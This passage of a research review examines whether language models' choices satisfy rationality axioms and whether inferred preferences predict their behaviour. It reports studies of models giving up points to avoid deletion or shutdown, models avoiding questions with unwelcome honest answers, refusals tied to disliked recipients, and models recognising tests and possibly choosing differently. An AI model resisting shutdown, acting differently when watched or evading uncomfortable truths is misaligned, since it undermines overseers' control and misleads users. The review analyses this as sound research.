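| Measure | Requirement | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All of the model's probability goes to letters on the menu | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical investments are equally likely choices | 0.000 to 0.836 |
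| Monotonicity | The model leans towards an investment with a higher return and a lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | If the model leans towards A over B and B over C, it leans towards A over C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | As a worse investment gradually becomes a better one, the model's lean switches at some point | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third investment leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

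"Completeness" here means only that the model answers with one of the options offered, which has little to do with the axiom of that name. Llama 3.1 70B has the lowest score because it gave about a quarter of its probability to other tokens. A model with a preferential gap between two investments could still score 1 by choosing a letter at random.

Continuity is also a weak test. It starts from a reference investment that the model ranks between the two ends of the path, and the model passes if it leans toward the reference at some points along the path and away from it at others. A model whose preference jumps abruptly would pass as easily as one whose preference changes smoothly. The test varies returns and risks, so it doesn't show whether a model satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, which concerns probabilities.

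Reflexivity measures position bias. The menu offers the same investment twice, and the score is 1 minus the ratio of the difference between the two letters' probabilities to their sum. A 95 to 5 split scores 0.1, and nine of the twelve models scored below that. Position can also decide choices between different investments. For the seven models whose scores they could read directly, Buchanan and Foster compared each menu with its mirror image and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one investment was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14 per cent of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42 per cent of those where the two investments had about the same fitted utility.

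The last measure is how much the odds of choosing one investment over another change when a third, worse than both, is added to the menu. If the log odds between the original two change by D, the score is 2/(1 + exp(|D|)). Gemma 4 31B's score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 to a factor of about 1.2. A factor of 15 could turn odds of 20 to 1 into odds of 4 to 3. The model would still favour the same investment, but at temperature 1 it would choose it 57 per cent of the time instead of 95.

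This score favours models whose choices depend little on the investments' utility. An extra unit of utility, roughly a percentage point of return, changes the log odds of choosing an investment by 1.48 for Gemma but 0.039 for Llama. The extra option therefore shifted Gemma's comparison by the equivalent of about 1.8 percentage points of return and Llama's by about 4.2, which reverses their order. Buchanan and Foster's training runs show the same effect. They trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same aversion to risk but multiplied the differences in utility by one, two or four, and the scores were 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496 respectively. The independence of irrelevant alternatives fails for every model, but the scores are a poor guide to which model is least consistent.

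### Moral trade-offs

Moral choices are a harder test than investments because no two numbers summarise the options. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had five models judge which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs were of seven kinds, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. With six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, this gave 60 sets of 21 comparisons. Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each answer from the model's first token and checked every set against three models of probabilistic choice:

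- The weak utility model requires a single ranking in which the model has at least an even chance of choosing the higher-ranked wrong from every pair. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed.
- The high certainty model raises that chance to at least 90 per cent. Eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2.
- The general random utility model treats the agent as drawing a complete ranking at random for each choice, so that its probabilities are a mixture of rankings. Thirteen sets passed.

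A set can pass the weak test and fail the mixture test, or the reverse. Suppose an agent always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half the time. Its majority choices don't contradict the ranking A, B, C. But no mixture of rankings fits, because every ranking in it would have to place A above B and B above C, and the agent would then always pick A over C. The mixture test is especially strict for decisive models. A model that picks A over B and B over C 99 per cent of the time must pick A over C at least 98 per cent of the time to pass. The logit model and the normal-noise model in *Utility Engineering* are special cases of the general random utility model, so neither can exactly reproduce any of the 47 sets that failed.

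Wasson and colleagues conclude that most of the structure they found is weak or unstable. Yet 36 passes out of 60 is far above chance. A set of seven options contains 35 triples, and one cycle among them is enough to fail. A random agent would produce about nine cycles per set, so it would be unlikely to pass even once in 60 attempts. The 60 per cent pass rate is therefore compatible with cycles being rare, as they were among investments, but it is not evidence that these models apply a firm moral ranking.

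### What averaging can hide

Wasson and colleagues also tested each order of presentation separately, whereas Buchanan and Foster combined the two orders before looking for cycles, as did *Utility Engineering*. This matters because swapping the order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases. In one of these, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second least bad in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with the same result in both orders at three of the six severity levels.

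When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over orders and levels of severity, four of the five models now passed both the weak test and the mixture test, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed the mixture test on all twelve of its separate sets but passed it on its averages. In the invented example below, each order of presentation produces a cycle, but the averages fit the ranking A, B, C.

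| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Reversed order | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Averaging the log odds over both orders can also recover a real preference, because it removes a constant position bias. But Buchanan and Foster found that position bias varied from menu to menu for several models, so the correction is only approximate. A ranking based on averages may still predict how a model will choose across many prompts with the order shuffled, but it is much less reliable for predicting the choice on a single prompt, and most users send only one.

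### Lotteries and the effect of reasoning

Expected utility requires an agent to rank outcomes and to value each lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Utility Engineering* fitted utilities to both lotteries and outcomes, then measured how far each lottery's utility was from that average. The gap shrank as models became more capable. This was also true when models had to supply the probabilities themselves, as when comparing "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with victories by particular candidates.

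Testing whether a coin toss between two outcomes has the average of their fitted utilities tests the noise model as well as the axioms, because the fitted utilities get their scale from how reliably a model picks one option over another. If the noise is the same for every option, the toss has the average utility only if the model picks the better outcome over the toss as reliably as it picks the toss over the worse outcome. An agent could satisfy the independence axiom and still fail this test.

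Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern one at a time. For completeness, a model had to pick the same option when the order of the options was reversed. For transitivity, it compared three options in pairs. For continuity, it chose between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, and it had to switch only once as p rose from 0 to 100 per cent. For independence, it chose between $30 and $20, then between a 67 per cent chance of $30 and a 67 per cent chance of $20, with both gambles paying $10 otherwise.

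Across several families of models, versions that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than versions that answered immediately. But the prompts for continuity and independence instructed the model to maximise its monetary gain, so a model could pass those tests by following the instruction and calculating correctly, whatever its own preferences. A separate set of gambles that assigned no goal gives better evidence. On these, Qwen3 4B, a small model, switched sharply from the certain amount to the gamble as soon as the gamble had the higher expected value, but only with reasoning turned on. The axioms may therefore describe its calculations better than any preference it had beforehand.

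The same model almost always preferred a known 50 per cent chance of winning to an unknown chance. This may only mean that it thought the unknown chance was below 50 per cent. If it still preferred the known chance after the unknown gamble's winning and losing outcomes were swapped, its choices would violate Savage's axioms, because the two outcomes can't both have a probability below 50 per cent.

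Reasoning doesn't always remove position bias. When Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain their reasoning before answering, the estimated bias grew in all four and changed direction in one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage of being listed first rose from about 4.5 points of return to about 14. In contrast, Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models did better on their completeness test, which also penalises position bias. The difference may arise because Buchanan and Foster had selected their models for answering without reasoning.

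### Wording and forced answers

The most serious objection to this research is that its results depend as much on the format of the questions as on the model. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They changed only the format, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for the answer in words instead of a number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries.

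The wording of a prompt affects what a model prefers more than how consistently it chooses. Buchanan and Foster reworded their investment prompt in two ways for seven models. Transitivity never fell below 0.889, but for Llama 3.1 8B the estimated aversion to risk, β, fell from 0.0091 with the original wording to 0.00015 when the prompt was a compact table. Consider an investment with a return of 8 and a standard deviation of 15, and another with 12 and 30. The first estimate implies that the model chooses the safer investment with a probability of about 53 per cent, and the second that it chooses the riskier one with a probability of about 52 per cent, so it is close to indifferent in both cases. Its transitivity scores were still above 0.99 with both wordings because the measure depends only on which option the model is more likely to choose. Gemma 4 31B has much firmer preferences, and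 its β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050.

The best-known dispute concerns the value of human lives. *Utility Engineering* fitted the utility of saving N lives in a country as a ln N + b, and reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. This exchange rate is exp((b_Japan − b_US)/a_US), so it is very sensitive to the fitted numbers. Lowering the exponent from 2.3 to 1.6 would halve the rate from 10 to 5. Khan and colleagues report that the study's high-level findings did not replicate when they allowed a model to answer that it was indifferent.

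The original design's forced answers can still reveal indifference. A model that answers "A" whichever order the outcomes appear in is recorded as choosing each outcome half the time, which counts as a tie when the utilities are fitted. The investment results suggest that models choose by position when they have little reason to prefer either option. But forced answers can't show whether the model would have considered a slight preference worth acting on.

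An answer of "indifferent" is ambiguous too. Tak and colleagues print the reasoning of Qwen3 8B when it had to choose between receiving $20 and $30, with "Indifferent" as a third permitted answer. The reasoning concluded that "Indifferent" was correct because an AI can't receive money, but the model then answered that it preferred $30. Had it answered "Indifferent", that would have meant it rejected the premise of the question, not that it judged the two sums equally good. A model allowed to answer "Indifferent" when asked whose lives to save may do so for similar reasons. Khan and colleagues' result therefore casts doubt on the reported exchange rates without showing that the model values all lives equally. The small-improvement test could help here, because a model that is truly indifferent between saving ten people in one country and ten in another should prefer saving eleven in either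 country to saving ten in the other.

### Does next-word prediction rule out coherence?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that no amount of improvement could make a language model fully consistent. The argument assumes that an ideal model's probabilities for answers to related questions fit together, as if they all came from one set of opinions. Suppose a model is uncertain which of these rankings is right:

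| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

The probability that A ranks above B is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the probabilities that B ranks above C and that C ranks above A are also 0.6. If the model always gives the more likely answer, its choices form a cycle, which a money pump could exploit. These probabilities pass the mixture test that Wasson and colleagues used but fail the weak test.

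The same thing can happen to credences. Let X and Y be events that can't both occur. A model gives a probability of 0.4 to the hypothesis that their chances are 30 and 40 per cent, 0.3 to 10 and 20 per cent, and 0.3 to 20 and 10 per cent. Its most likely answers are 30 per cent for X and 40 per cent for Y, which add up to 70. But the last two hypotheses both put the chance of "X or Y" at 30 per cent, and their combined probability is 0.6, so the model's most likely answer for "X or Y" is 30 per cent. If it buys $100 bets on X and Y at these prices and sells one on "X or Y", it pays $70, receives $30, and loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty could answer with the weighted averages of 21, 25 and 46 per cent, which do add up.

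The examples are correct, but they show only that cycles can happen. If one ranking has a probability above one half, the most likely answers all follow it and can't form a cycle. Goldstein recognises a condition of this kind and argues that training pushes models towards greater uncertainty. Even with that uncertainty, cycles are not inevitable. For example, suppose a logit agent picks A over B at odds of 3 to 2, B over C at 2 to 1, and A over C at 3 to 1. A mixture of rankings in which none has a probability above one third gives these odds, so they satisfy Goldstein's assumption, yet the agent's more likely choices follow the ranking A, B, C.

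A model that samples its answers will sometimes contradict itself unless its probabilities are all 0 or 1, so Goldstein is right that such a model isn't ideally rational. How often this happens depends on the model. Goldstein also allows that a model may be able to stay consistent within a single conversation, where its earlier answers are part of its input. A model that writes out its reasoning could also calculate the weighted averages before it answers.

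### Where the axioms hold

Transitivity has the strongest support. When researchers average over the order of the options, nearly all the models tested rarely choose in cycles among investments, and the most capable models rarely do so among much more varied outcomes. In moral trade-offs with a fixed order, GPT-5.2's choices formed a ranking in 10 of 12 sets and DeepSeek V3.2's in 9, while the other three models averaged fewer than six.

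There is less evidence on independence, mainly the improving fit for lotteries in *Utility Engineering* and tests in which the prompt supplied the goal. None of these studies shows that models have complete preferences in the axiom's sense, since forcing a choice makes any agent's preferences look complete. All twelve language models that Buchanan and Foster tested violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the logit model requires.

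A fitted utility function can therefore predict fairly well which of two very different options a model will choose, but it is a poor guide to close decisions or to how strong a preference is. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet are among the most recent models in these studies, and their makers have since released stronger ones. If the trend in *Utility Engineering* has continued, newer models should produce fewer cycles. Position effects may not fade in the same way, because Claude 4.6 Sonnet completed every ranking of investments correctly and still gave nearly all its probability to one of two identical options.

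## Do inferred preferences predict what AI systems do elsewhere?

An agent that always picks the option with the longer description chooses consistently, whatever it wants. A utility function fitted to half of its choices will predict the other half very well, because both halves come from the same kind of question. The function will fail to predict what the agent does when there are no descriptions to compare, such as when it writes an essay. Predicting behavior in a new setting is therefore a stronger test of an inferred preference than consistency. The preference passes only if whatever produced the original choices also affects what the agent does in the new setting.

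A failed prediction is harder to interpret. A waiter may prefer one customer to another and still serve both equally well, because doing the job properly matters more. A language model trained to help every user might do the same. The failure shows that the preference doesn't affect this behaviour, but it doesn't rule out an effect on other behaviour.

The original choices are also better evidence if the model has to act on them, because when a choice is hypothetical, the model may just repeat what people usually write about such choices.

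### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues designed three experiments in which models start work on whichever option they pick. One experiment compared tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, with creative ones, such as writing metaphors. Each choice was between n and 2n items of the same task, with n running from 5 to 80 for most tasks. For each model and task, they estimated how often the model chose the shorter version at each output length, then averaged this over the lengths the model typically produced. The gap is the difference between the tedious and creative rates, so a model that chose the shorter version 80 per cent of the time for tedious work and 50 per cent for creative work would have a gap of 0.3.

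The gap was larger in models that scored higher on a general index of capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reasoned before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never did. With only nine models, a correlation of at least 0.58 would arise by chance about one time in ten.

The models may be avoiding mistakes rather than tedium. A list of 160 temperatures offers 160 chances to make a mistake, whereas a metaphor can be dull but not incorrect. A model rewarded in training for correct answers might therefore choose the shorter list. Testing repetitive tasks with no wrong answers, such as writing out arbitrary numbers, would help separate the two explanations.

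In another experiment, the model repeatedly picked one of two questions and answered it. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from Quora and covered nine categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. The other 20 were "leisure" questions. Wang and colleagues created these by asking models to write about anything they wanted, then having Llama 3.3 70B invent questions that could have prompted the results. For example, an essay on fungi became a question about what makes fungi so special.

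Leisure questions ranked highest for nearly all of the twenty models, and requests for ethical judgements or recommendations ranked low for every one. The gap between the highest and lowest categories was typically over 600 points on the Elo scale used in chess. With a 600-point gap, the higher-rated option is chosen about 97 per cent of the time.

What models wrote freely predicted which questions they would choose, which is some evidence of prediction across settings. But the term "leisure" overstates the result. Llama labelled 336 of the 400 free essays "contemplative", and the next most popular category was explaining concepts, so the models may just favour abstract explanation. Their free choices also changed when they had a terminal and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

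The models also labelled a larger set of questions for 15 features, so Wang and colleagues could estimate each feature's effect with the others held constant. A question scored high for "uncomfortable truth" if the person asking would probably not welcome an honest answer. A high score lowered the question's rating by 310 Elo points, which means a model would choose it over an otherwise similar question only about 14 per cent of the time. All twenty models showed this aversion. Wang and colleagues call it covert sycophancy, because the models avoid disappointing people by not choosing their questions.

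The estimate relies on each model's own labels of which questions are uncomfortable, and these labels agreed only moderately across models. A model that tends to avoid a question may also be more likely to label it uncomfortable. Users rarely let a chatbot choose between two questions. If the aversion matters in ordinary use, models should give vaguer or shorter answers to uncomfortable questions, but this experiment did not test that.

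For the occupational tasks, Wang and colleagues took 180 assignments in nine sectors from GDPval, a collection of realistic work tasks. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest. The models agreed with one another less than they did about question categories, with a median rank correlation between pairs of models of 0.53 rather than 0.79.

Developers run similar tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports on task preferences in the system cards it publishes with new models. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company had models choose between pairs drawn from 3,600 synthetic tasks. The best predictors of a model's choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult the tasks were. Mythos Preview's choices had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model tested, and it was the first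 to show a statistically significant preference for tasks that required more autonomy. *Model Welfare Assessment*, from the same summary, adds that the model's expressed preferences correlated with internal representations of emotion. Anthropic has since published cards for newer models, including those reviewed in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

Mythos Preview's preference for difficult tasks is some evidence, though not strong, against the idea that capable models choose short lists because long ones are harder. Wang and colleagues didn't test Mythos Preview, and a difficult problem differs from a long series of easy ones.

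### Fewer cycles or less position bias?

Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models produced fewer cycles. On the questions, the correlation between capability and cycle frequency was −0.67. But position bias can also cause cycles. The order of the options was random, so a model that always picked the first one would produce as many cycles as an agent that chose by tossing a coin.

Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the most biased models, those that would pick one position at least 76 per cent of the time when the options were equally attractive. On the questions, this removed six models and weakened the correlation to −0.60. The rank correlation, which ignores the size of the differences between models, fell from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. On the occupational tasks, it removed seven models and left a correlation of −0.25,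 which could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues reply that the unfiltered results are more representative, because cyclic choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is a good reason to use the unfiltered results when testing whether a model's choices can be exploited. But it doesn't show that more capable models have more coherent preferences among tasks, since they may just have less position bias. Models that reasoned before answering had less than half as much position bias as the others on questions, and about a quarter as much on occupational tasks. Wang and colleagues also remove position bias when they estimate how much a model likes each task, but leave it in when they measure coherence.

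The finding that preferences become stronger with capability is less vulnerable to this problem because it is based on the corrected estimates. The correlation between capability and preference strength was 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for occupational tasks.

### Do models know what their decisions imply?

Experimenters can also compare a model's decisions with the preferences it reports. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical diagnosis. The models faced the same problem as the scan system, except that they could also defer the decision. To separate beliefs from preferences, the researchers used one prompt to have each model estimate the probability that a patient had a condition. In another prompt with the same medical information, the model diagnosed the patient as ill or healthy, or deferred.

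Yamin and colleagues then used the logit model to find the penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that best fitted the decisions. Suppose these penalties are 1, 4 and 0.5, and the patient is ill with probability p. The expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing illness, 4p for diagnosing health and 0.5 for deferring. The best decision is therefore to diagnose health if p is below 0.125, diagnose illness if p is above 0.5, and defer in between. If the penalty for deferring were only 0.05, deferring would be best at every probability from 0.0125 to 0.95.

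The models also reported the costs they would use, both for the task in general and for particular patients. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's own probabilities, implied the decision the model made.

| Model | Fitted costs | Costs reported in general | Costs reported for the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
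| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

All the models tended to exaggerate how much more weight they gave to missed cases than to false alarms, so someone who relied on a model's own account would often predict its decisions badly.

Yamin and colleagues appear to have scored the fitted costs on the same decisions they used to fit them, which favours those costs in the comparison. The fit adjusted only two cost ratios, so this advantage probably can't explain why the fitted costs led by more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. It could explain their lead of less than one point over the costs Llama reported for each case. Fitted costs can also match a model's decisions well even if the model doesn't weigh costs carefully. In some settings the models almost always deferred, and any very low cost of deferral would reproduce that.

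### Changing the costs or the probabilities

Predicting what happens after an intervention is a harder test. Yamin and colleagues told the models to use particular costs, and measured how much this reduced the total cost of their decisions, calculated with those costs. They predicted this reduction by assuming that each model would adopt the new costs and keep its old probabilities. In other prompts, they supplied the true probability of illness and assumed that the model would adopt it and keep its old costs. They also repeated both calculations with costs fitted to the decisions the model made after the change.

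| What the prompt supplied | Costs used in the calculation | Correlation with the actual reduction |
|---|---|---|
| New costs | The costs in the prompt | 0.56 |
| New costs | Costs fitted to the new decisions | 0.91 |
| True probability | The model's original costs | −0.26 |
| True probability | Costs fitted to the new decisions | 0.75 |

Only the correlations of 0.56 and −0.26 concern predictions an observer could have made in advance. The other two show that the logit model can still describe the decisions once the observer has seen them. Even the 0.56 is weaker evidence than it seems, because an AI model whose decisions start far from the requested costs has more room to improve, whatever explains its behaviour.

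The increase from 0.56 to 0.91 suggests that the error came mainly from models not adopting the costs exactly. Some moved only part of the way towards them, and others went too far. GPT-5 moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 per cent of settings with high reasoning and 25 per cent with minimal reasoning.

The negative correlation has a different cause. When the prompt included a probability, the models deferred less, so the fitted penalty for deferring rose. Supplying a probability was supposed to change only their beliefs, but it also changed their apparent preferences.

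This happened even when the number was the model's own earlier estimate. If the model had been basing its decisions on that estimate, repeating it should have changed nothing. The model may normally decide in some other way, such as deferring whenever a medical question seems uncertain, and weigh probabilities only when the prompt contains one. That would explain why, with the true probability in the prompt, the fitted costs matched 99.2 per cent of the decisions of GPT-5 with high reasoning, up from 74.6 per cent. Alternatively, the model may defer because it treats its own estimate as unreliable, but treat a number in the prompt as reliable. Either way, costs fitted to one kind of prompt don't apply to the other.

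Yamin and colleagues checked whether errors in the reported probabilities could have distorted the fitted costs. Random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10 per cent changed the median cost ratios in the original prompts by at most 2.5 per cent. Random reporting errors are therefore unlikely to explain the results, but a model may still consistently report a different probability from the one it acts on.

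### General principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, also looked for gaps between models' stated principles and their choices. They asked models about general principles and then about specific scenarios. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five was acceptable, and chose to steer a driverless car into one pedestrian to spare five others. When swerving would hit two people instead of one, the model chose not to swerve.

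Gu and colleagues compared models' answers to 23 general questions with their answers to several scenarios for each question. The probability of favouring a principle differed between the two by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to most of the general questions.

The study calls the choices in the scenarios revealed preferences, but Wang and colleagues reject that label because the scenarios were hypothetical. Some of the answers don't conflict, since someone who would sacrifice one person to save five can consistently refuse to sacrifice two. Another general question was whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner, which is about people and not the model's preferences.

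The scenarios that went with that question still show that a model's explanation can leave out something that affected its choice, as with the reported costs in the medical study. GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive of two partners when told it was Peter, but the richer one when told it was Kate, who had the same looks and income as Peter. When asked to justify Kate's choice, it mentioned compatibility and financial security but not gender, the only thing the experimenters had changed.

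### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

A preference matters little in practice if it affects only a model's answers to questions about preferences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured five unnamed models' preferences among 72 possible recipients of donations, then tested whether those preferences affected the models' advice, refusals and work. The preferences were stable across two ways of measuring them: rankings derived from pairwise choices correlated at 0.91 or higher with rankings the models gave directly.

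When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to support, the models' recommendations correlated almost perfectly with their preferences (0.94 to 0.98). But asking "which should I donate to?" is similar to asking "which do you prefer?", especially as the prompt told the model that the decision was subjective. Refusals are further removed from the original question. All five models more often refused to give advice about recipients they liked less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. A user asking about such a recipient might have to try again without knowing why. But a controversial recipient could make a model both less favourable and more cautious, so the preference may not have caused the refusals.

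Effects on the quality of work were much weaker. Slama and colleagues had the models answer yes-or-no questions about short passages, and told them that correct answers would help a user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient. Another tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, and two showed no clear pattern. For one of the first two, the correlation between preference and accuracy was fairly high, at 0.64, but accuracy rose only from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred, a difference no user would notice.

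Inferred preferences had no significant effect on longer tasks that required tools, such as web research and computer security challenges. However, these tests covered only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect. Training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of preferences, or the preferences may be shallow associations learned from text. The first possibility is more worrying for safety, because the preferences could then reappear where that training has less influence.

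Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferred outcomes motivate models. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities, saving animals and adopting policies. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Three other language models compared pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

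Entries written for a preferred outcome beat entries written for one the model ranked low 51.2 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so the experiment rules out a large average effect but not a very small one. A bigger difference in utility didn't raise the win rate, and on the essays, neither did letting the models reason first.

Other changes to the prompt did affect quality. Stressing the importance of doing well produced the better entry 76.8 per cent of the time, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61.2 per cent of the time. The models could therefore write better than they normally did, and the judges could detect the improvement.

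But an instruction to try hard is an imperfect comparison, because it also indicates what kind of answer to produce. Entries written under it were longer and used rarer words. A promise to save lives gives no such guidance, so a model that already aimed to give the user a suitable answer might have no reason to change it, however much it valued the prize.

Harmful outcomes are a more serious complication. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' entries beat those with no outcome attached only 40.5 per cent of the time, even after outright refusals were removed. Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because training had probably taught models to oppose them, but did not fit utilities to them. The result may reflect a learned reluctance to assist with harm, or a strong dislike of the outcome may have affected effort. If the second explanation is right, preferences may affect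 effort only when the outcome is bad enough. An experimenter could check this by measuring the models' utilities for the harmful outcomes and testing whether entries get worse as those utilities fall.

The models may also not have believed the prize was real. In the forum discussion *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, one participant points out that it is hard to put human lives at stake in an essay task realistically. The reply is that making the stakes more obvious also gives the model hints about the experiment's purpose, and that models will act on those hints.

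### Giving up points to avoid shutdown

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, looked for preferences by testing what models would give up points to avoid or gain. Eight models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The prompt included an instruction to maximise points and a warning that choosing 3 would bring a penalty for the model, such as deletion, shutdown or less computing power. The penalty's severity ranged from 0 to 10, and each model faced every level 50 times. A model that preferred to avoid the penalty should choose 3 when the severity is 0 and stop doing so at some higher level. Another version offered free time for choosing 2.

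Mikaelson and colleagues tested 48 combinations of a model and a penalty or reward. They judged that five showed coherent trade-offs, 17 showed weak ones and 26 showed none. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the extra point at any severity of deletion above zero, but ignored the threat of shutdown at every level. The researchers conclude that current models lack unified preferences.

The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. An agent that always takes the points may have coherent preferences and care more about the points, or about following the instruction to maximise them, than about the consequence. The classification also gives its highest rating to choices that change gradually with severity. But an agent with firm preferences would switch abruptly at the level where the consequence outweighs the points, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with deletion between levels 4 and 5.

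A model might also avoid deletion only because a deleted player can't earn more points. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that the current round was the last. They report that the changes in behaviour did not fit a strategy of only collecting points, so the models may also have been averse to deletion for some other reason.

All the consequences were hypothetical, so a model that didn't expect to be deleted had nothing to lose by choosing 3. This may explain an apparent conflict with the results on leisure. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices in the game didn't change with the amount of free time on offer, although it was one of the twenty models in the study by Wang and colleagues, where leisure questions were popular. The game only mentioned free time in the prompt, whereas models in the other study went on to answer the questions they picked. The two studies may also measure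 different things, since a model could enjoy a topic without wanting time off.

### Prediction between similar settings

Inferred preferences may predict behaviour better when they are inferred from a similar situation. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested this with three games in which individual and group interests conflict. One was a public goods game, where each player decides how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. The prompts gave the models personas with 24 combinations of priorities.

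Abels and colleagues described each player by how much it valued its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. They also allowed for mistakes and habits, such as looking only one step ahead, repeating the previous move or occasionally choosing at random. Otherwise, an observer might mistake a player's poor planning for selfishness.

Preferences inferred from 15 standard tests did not consistently predict how models played three games, but a description fitted to play in one game had some predictive value in the other two. This could be because the standard tests usually isolate one value at a time, whereas several values compete in the games. The fitted descriptions also include habits, so some of their success may come from a tendency to repeat moves rather than from stable values. These results suggest that anyone who wants to predict how a model will negotiate or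 share resources would do better to watch it do something similar before relying on a questionnaire.

### Models that suspect a test

Recent language models often recognise that they are being evaluated, and may choose differently when they do. Wang and colleagues give two reasons to think this matters less for their experiments than for most: the model has to do the task it picks, whether or not it suspects a test, and it's hard to guess which choice would make a good impression.

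Neither reason is conclusive. A model that suspects it is being tested may also conclude that nobody needs the sorted list, so it might choose the shorter list in an experiment but not for a real customer. No answer is obviously right when the choice is between real estate and engineering, but a model could easily guess that it should avoid obscene questions.

The likely effect of a model suspecting a test depends on the experiment. A model trying to look helpful and honest would presumably accept the longer list and answer the uncomfortable question, so suspicion would tend to hide those two aversions. It would also favour questions where it could be more useful and avoid risky ones, and Wang and colleagues found both patterns. In the game that Mikaelson and colleagues designed, a model that recognised a test of self-preservation might take the points to seem safe. In the writing competition,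 a model that suspected the sponsor was imaginary would have no reason to write better. A null result is therefore weaker evidence when the model can easily doubt that the stakes are real.

Experimenters could make the same choice look more or less like a test and see whether the answers change. With models that write out their reasoning, they could also compare runs that mention a test with runs that don't, although a model may treat a prompt as a test without mentioning it. That comparison wouldn't have worked for Slama and colleagues, who kept reasoning to a minimum and call the effect of test awareness on their results unclear. Researchers could instead study records of ordinary use, which avoid prompts written by experimenters but contain few cases where a user lets the model choose between two tasks.

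## Does an inferred preference belong to the model, to its role or to the observer's description?

It is less clear whose preferences a language model's choices reveal than a person's, because one trained network can play many characters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* measured how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, valued 6,000 tasks, first with no instructions about its character and then with six prompts that each described a character. As a mathematician, Gemma liked physics problems and disliked romantic comedy. As a "slacker", it liked questions it could answer in a few words. The correlation between any two of the seven sets of fitted utilities was at most 0.51. The utilities of Damien Kross, a cruel character, had a correlation of −0.15 with those of the default assistant.

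### Consistency within a role

Suppose the mathematician ranks a proof above a one-line definition, and the definition above a short story. The slacker ranks the definition first, the story second and the proof last. An observer might record the mathematician choosing the proof over the definition, and the slacker choosing the definition over the story and the story over the proof. Taken together, these choices form a cycle, although each character's ranking is transitive.

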